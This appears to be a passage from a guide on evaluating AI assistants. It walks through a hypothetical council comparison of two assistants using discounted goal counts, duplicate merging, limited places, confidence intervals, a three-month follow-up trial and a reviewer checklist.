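### Counting, then discounting

Within 60 minutes, A adds 40 goals for skilled users and 4 for less skilled ones, an average of 22. B adds 16 and 10, an average of 13. The company that makes A could advertise that A adds almost 70 per cent more goals than B.

Before the test, the evaluator had settled on discounting for effort at 0.03 per minute, which halves a goal's weight every 23 minutes. A ten-minute goal then counts as 0.741 and an hour-long goal as 0.165:

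- A: 3 × 0.741 + 19 × 0.165 = 5.4
- B: 9 × 0.741 + 4 × 0.165 = 7.3

B is now ahead, but the order depends on the rate. Levinson's formula gives a break-even rate of ln(15/6)/50, or about 0.018 per minute, at which both assistants score 8.8. A leads at any lower rate. At the break-even rate, a goal's weight halves every 38 minutes, so a council whose residents have plenty of free time could reasonably prefer A. An evaluator who stopped here could recommend B only for people who value their time fairly highly.

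### Merging duplicates

The 36 hour-long goals that A adds for skilled users cover only 12 different outcomes. Each outcome appears three times because the detailed list has separate entries for achieving it by letter, by online form and by phone. Hardly anyone who wins an appeal cares which of the three they used. Before the test, the evaluator had prepared both the detailed list and a version that merges these duplicates. The evaluator found no other duplicates among the goals that either assistant added.

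On the merged list, A adds 16 goals for skilled users instead of 40, and its average falls from 22 to 10. B's average stays at 13, so B now scores higher even on the plain count. With decay, A's score falls from 5.4 to 3.4.

Merging also settles the argument about the decay rate, because B now has the higher average at any rate. It leads by 9 goals to 3 within 10 minutes and by 13 to 10 within 60 minutes. But the result now depends on which entries are merged. If the 36 entries had contained more than 18 different outcomes, A would still lead the plain count. The evaluator should therefore publish both lists, so that readers who disagree about what counts as a duplicate can recalculate the result.

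### Limited places

Four of the ten-minute goals that B adds for each group, such as getting an appointment with a free housing solicitor, are rival. There are places for only half the people who would take them, so the evaluator counts the four goals as two. B's ten-minute goals fall from 10 to 8 for skilled users and from 8 to 6 for less skilled ones, and its average score falls from 7.3 to 5.8. None of the goals that A adds is rival, so its score stays at 3.4.

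Counting half of these goals may still give B too much credit, because other residents might have taken the same appointments if B had never existed. In the worst case, B only changes who gets them, and the town gains nothing from any of the four. B's score would then be 4.4, still higher than A's, but A would again lead on the plain count, by 10 goals to 9.

### Results by group

After these adjustments, less skilled users gain 1.8 discounted goals from A and 4.8 from B. Skilled users gain 4.9 from A and 6.9 from B. Publishing the two groups' results separately lets the council weight them by its own population. If 80 per cent of its residents are less skilled, the average gains are 2.4 for A and 5.2 for B.

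The inequality between the groups depends on the time limit. Within ten minutes, A adds twice as many goals for skilled users as for less skilled ones (4 and 2). Within an hour, it adds four times as many (16 and 4). *New paper out* (2019), a blog post about a study of future transport projects, reports that inequality also depends on the travel-time limit.

The group figures also show an advantage of A for skilled users that the average hid. Once the evaluator allows for limited places, A adds 16 goals for these users within an hour and B adds 14. A is therefore the better choice for skilled users who care little about how long a task takes, meaning those with decay rates below about 0.008 per minute.

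The comparison so far treats every goal as equally important, but hour-long goals such as appeals may matter more than ten-minute ones. If each hour-long goal mattered three times as much, A and B would tie for skilled users. For less skilled users, B would stay ahead however much weight hour-long goals received, because both assistants add two of them and B adds more ten-minute goals. The council can ask residents whether an appeal is worth at least three bookings.

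### Allowing for chance

The evaluator resamples the participants many times and recalculates the scores each time. Suppose this gives the following 95 per cent intervals for B's lead over A. The differences here and below come from unrounded scores.

| Group | B's lead, in discounted goals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Skilled | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Less skilled | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |

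*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and economics, recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI, because early studies of a technology set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. B's lead among skilled users has a p-value of about 0.006, so the evaluator should call it suggestive.

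B's lead is one goal larger among less skilled users than among skilled ones. The interval for that difference runs from −1 to 3, so the evaluator cannot claim that B suits less skilled users especially well. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing whether the effect exists.

### Three months later

The test measured what people could do when someone asked them to try. To find out what people do in ordinary life, the council randomly assigns 600 other residents to be offered A, B or only the usual help, with 100 skilled and 100 less skilled people in each group. Before the draw, everyone marks the goals on the list that they want to attain in the next three months. The council then checks its records to see which goals they attained.

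The table tracks the goals that each assistant made newly reachable, based on the merged list and before adjusting for limited places. For simplicity, we assume that nobody in the usual-help group attained any of these goals, so the last row also shows the gain from each assistant.

| Goals per person | A, skilled | A, less skilled | B, skilled | B, less skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly reachable in the test | 16 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
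| Not wanted during the three months | 10.4 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Wanted but never tried | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Tried without success | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Attained | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Skilled users attained 0.6 more goals each with B than with A (interval 0.3 to 0.9). Less skilled users attained only 0.1 more (interval −0.1 to 0.3), even though B's lead in the test was larger for them.

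The follow-up also reverses the assistants' ranking on equality. In the test, skilled users gained 3.1 more discounted goals than less skilled users from A and 2.1 more from B, so B looked more equal. In the follow-up, skilled users attained 0.3 more goals than less skilled users with A and 0.8 more with B.

The evaluator can still say that B brings more goals within reach of both groups. It would be wrong to say that B helps less skilled residents attain more than A does, or that it narrows the gap between the groups, though a careless reader might have concluded both from the scores before the follow-up.

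Most of the unused goals are no cause for concern, because people had no use for them during those three months, though some may be worth having as options anyway. It is more worrying that less skilled users of B never tried 2.6 of the 4 goals they wanted.

### Why people leave reachable goals alone

A model of job search helps to explain this. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, treat every vacancy as a lottery. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so people apply only if the job is good enough to make up for both. In a simplified version, with everything measured in hours, a goal is worth trying if its value is more than

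(k + R)/p − R

where k is the effort of trying, R is the pain of failing and p is the chance of success. Suppose an appeal takes two hours, and losing it would feel as bad as an hour's work. A claimant with an even chance should try if winning is worth more than 5 hours to her. An assistant that cuts the work to one hour lowers this to 3. But if she believes that her chance is only one in five, she needs the appeal to be worth more than 9 hours, even with the assistant. Her pessimism outweighs the effort it saves.

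In Bied and colleagues' model, people know their chances, but real job seekers often misjudge them. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a large experiment with the French public employment service. Most online job-search tools encourage people to look at a wider range of occupations, but the researchers identified a large group of pessimistic job seekers whose main problems were low effort and low aspirations. A motivational intervention made people search harder, raised the lowest wage they would accept and improved their chances of finding work. If less skilled residents in the example are similarly pessimistic, the council should try encouragement before it pays for an assistant with a longer list of goals.

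People may also avoid something they could do well. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a recruitment platform that required applicants to complete an interview with an AI. Three-quarters of those invited never completed it. Completion appeared to depend more on how motivated people were to find a job than on how well they were likely to perform. Because recruiters required the interview, the drop-out rate may be higher than for a tool designed to help its users. But a test that pays people to take part would miss this kind of drop-out.

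Counting how often people try each goal, instead of using the score, can mislead, as Bied and colleagues show. An application shows that a job seeker thought the vacancy worth the trouble, but not how much she stood to gain. The error was modest in their experiments, where recommendations based on predicted applications did almost as well as ones designed to maximise job seekers' welfare. Attempts are therefore useful evidence of what people value, as long as the evaluator also records their outcomes.

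Attaining more goals doesn't prove that people are better off, either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Their long-term well-being was no better than the control group's. A single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of months of use, but the council should ask about well-being directly instead of inferring it from completed goals.

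### The results table

| Measure, in goals per person | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count within 10 minutes | 3 | 9 |
| Count within 60 minutes | 22 | 13 |
| Count within 60 minutes, duplicates merged | 10 | 13 |
| Decay only | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Decay, duplicates merged | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Decay, duplicates merged, limited places | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| The same, skilled users | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| The same, less skilled users | 1.8 | 4.8 |
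| Attained in three months, skilled users | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Attained in three months, less skilled users | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The evaluator should publish every row. A reader who saw only the count within 60 minutes would choose A, and a reader who saw only the adjusted score for less skilled users would expect far too much of B.

### A model statement of findings

The guidelines for AI trials provide a useful pattern for a claim. The pattern includes the people, what the researchers assigned them to, the task, the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the limits of the finding. A claim that does not fit this pattern usually goes beyond the evidence.

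The choice of verb also affects how certain a finding sounds. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, propose standard wording for reviews of medical evidence, based on the size and certainty of an effect. Reviewers would write that a treatment "reduces" a symptom when certainty is high, that it "probably" or "likely" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and that it "may" reduce it when certainty is low. In a survey of 110 people who write or use such reviews, 52 per cent rejected "likely" as a description of low-certainty evidence. Certainty depends on the quality and relevance of the studies as well as on the width of the interval.

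Before the trial, the council decided that a difference of a quarter of a goal per person would matter. The whole interval for skilled users is above that, but the evidence comes from one trial in one town, so "probably" is appropriate. The interval for less skilled users includes both no difference and one just large enough to matter, so the statement uses "may":

In a test with 100 residents, assistant B brought 5.8 more goals per person within reach than no assistant, and assistant A brought 3.4 more, after adjusting for effort, duplicates and limited places (difference 2.5, 95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). In a separate three-month randomised trial, offering B instead of A probably helped skilled users attain more goals (0.6 more each, interval 0.3 to 0.9), but may have made little or no difference to less skilled users (0.1 more each, interval −0.1 to 0.3). These findings apply to the versions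 tested, in this town. The trial did not measure well-being or any losses to other residents.

### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers can use the following questions to judge another team's evaluation. The guidelines call a careful trial that measures the wrong outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question", so the first few questions can end the review early.

1. **Whose power does the score measure?** The method that Song and colleagues developed, for example, measures an AI agent's influence, not its users'.
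2. **What is on the list of goals, and who froze it and when?** Ask for the entries that produced the winner's lead, and count how many different outcomes they contain.
3. **What could people do before?** Check whether the comparison includes existing help, such as an advice office.
4. **Whose minutes does the discount use?** It should use the user's time. Ask for the decay rate or time limit at which the ranking reverses, and whether real users fall on both sides of it.
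5. **How much more would some goals have to matter to change the winner?** If the answer is three times, the authors need evidence about what users value.
6. **Which goals have limited places?** Look for results for people who did not have the assistant, and for the total number of places filled.
7. **What did each group gain, and who is missing?** The report should count people who dropped out or never logged in, and say whether the authors chose the groups before seeing the results.
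8. **How large is the uncertainty?** In a review of 445 tests of language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
9. **Could something other than the assistant explain the difference?** The company may have updated the model halfway through, or people in the comparison group may have used a chatbot of their own. One assistant may also have come with a better screen layout or more training.
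10. **Has anyone checked the score against later outcomes?** Heitzig and Potham leave the empirical validation of their measure to a companion paper. Bean and colleagues found that about half of the tests they reviewed came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.
11. **Did the developers train or select the assistant using this score?** If they did, as Ellis and colleagues did with an approximation of empowerment, look for a test that played no part in development.
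12. **Can someone else repeat the calculation?** The guidelines cite a study of social and behavioural research in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent came close to the original estimate. Without the raw counts, a reviewer cannot tell which kind of result this is.
13. **Who paid for the study, and what harms did it look for?** Free access to a company's model is a form of support that the authors should declare. They should report lost skills, regretted decisions and other harms for every group, including the one without an assistant.
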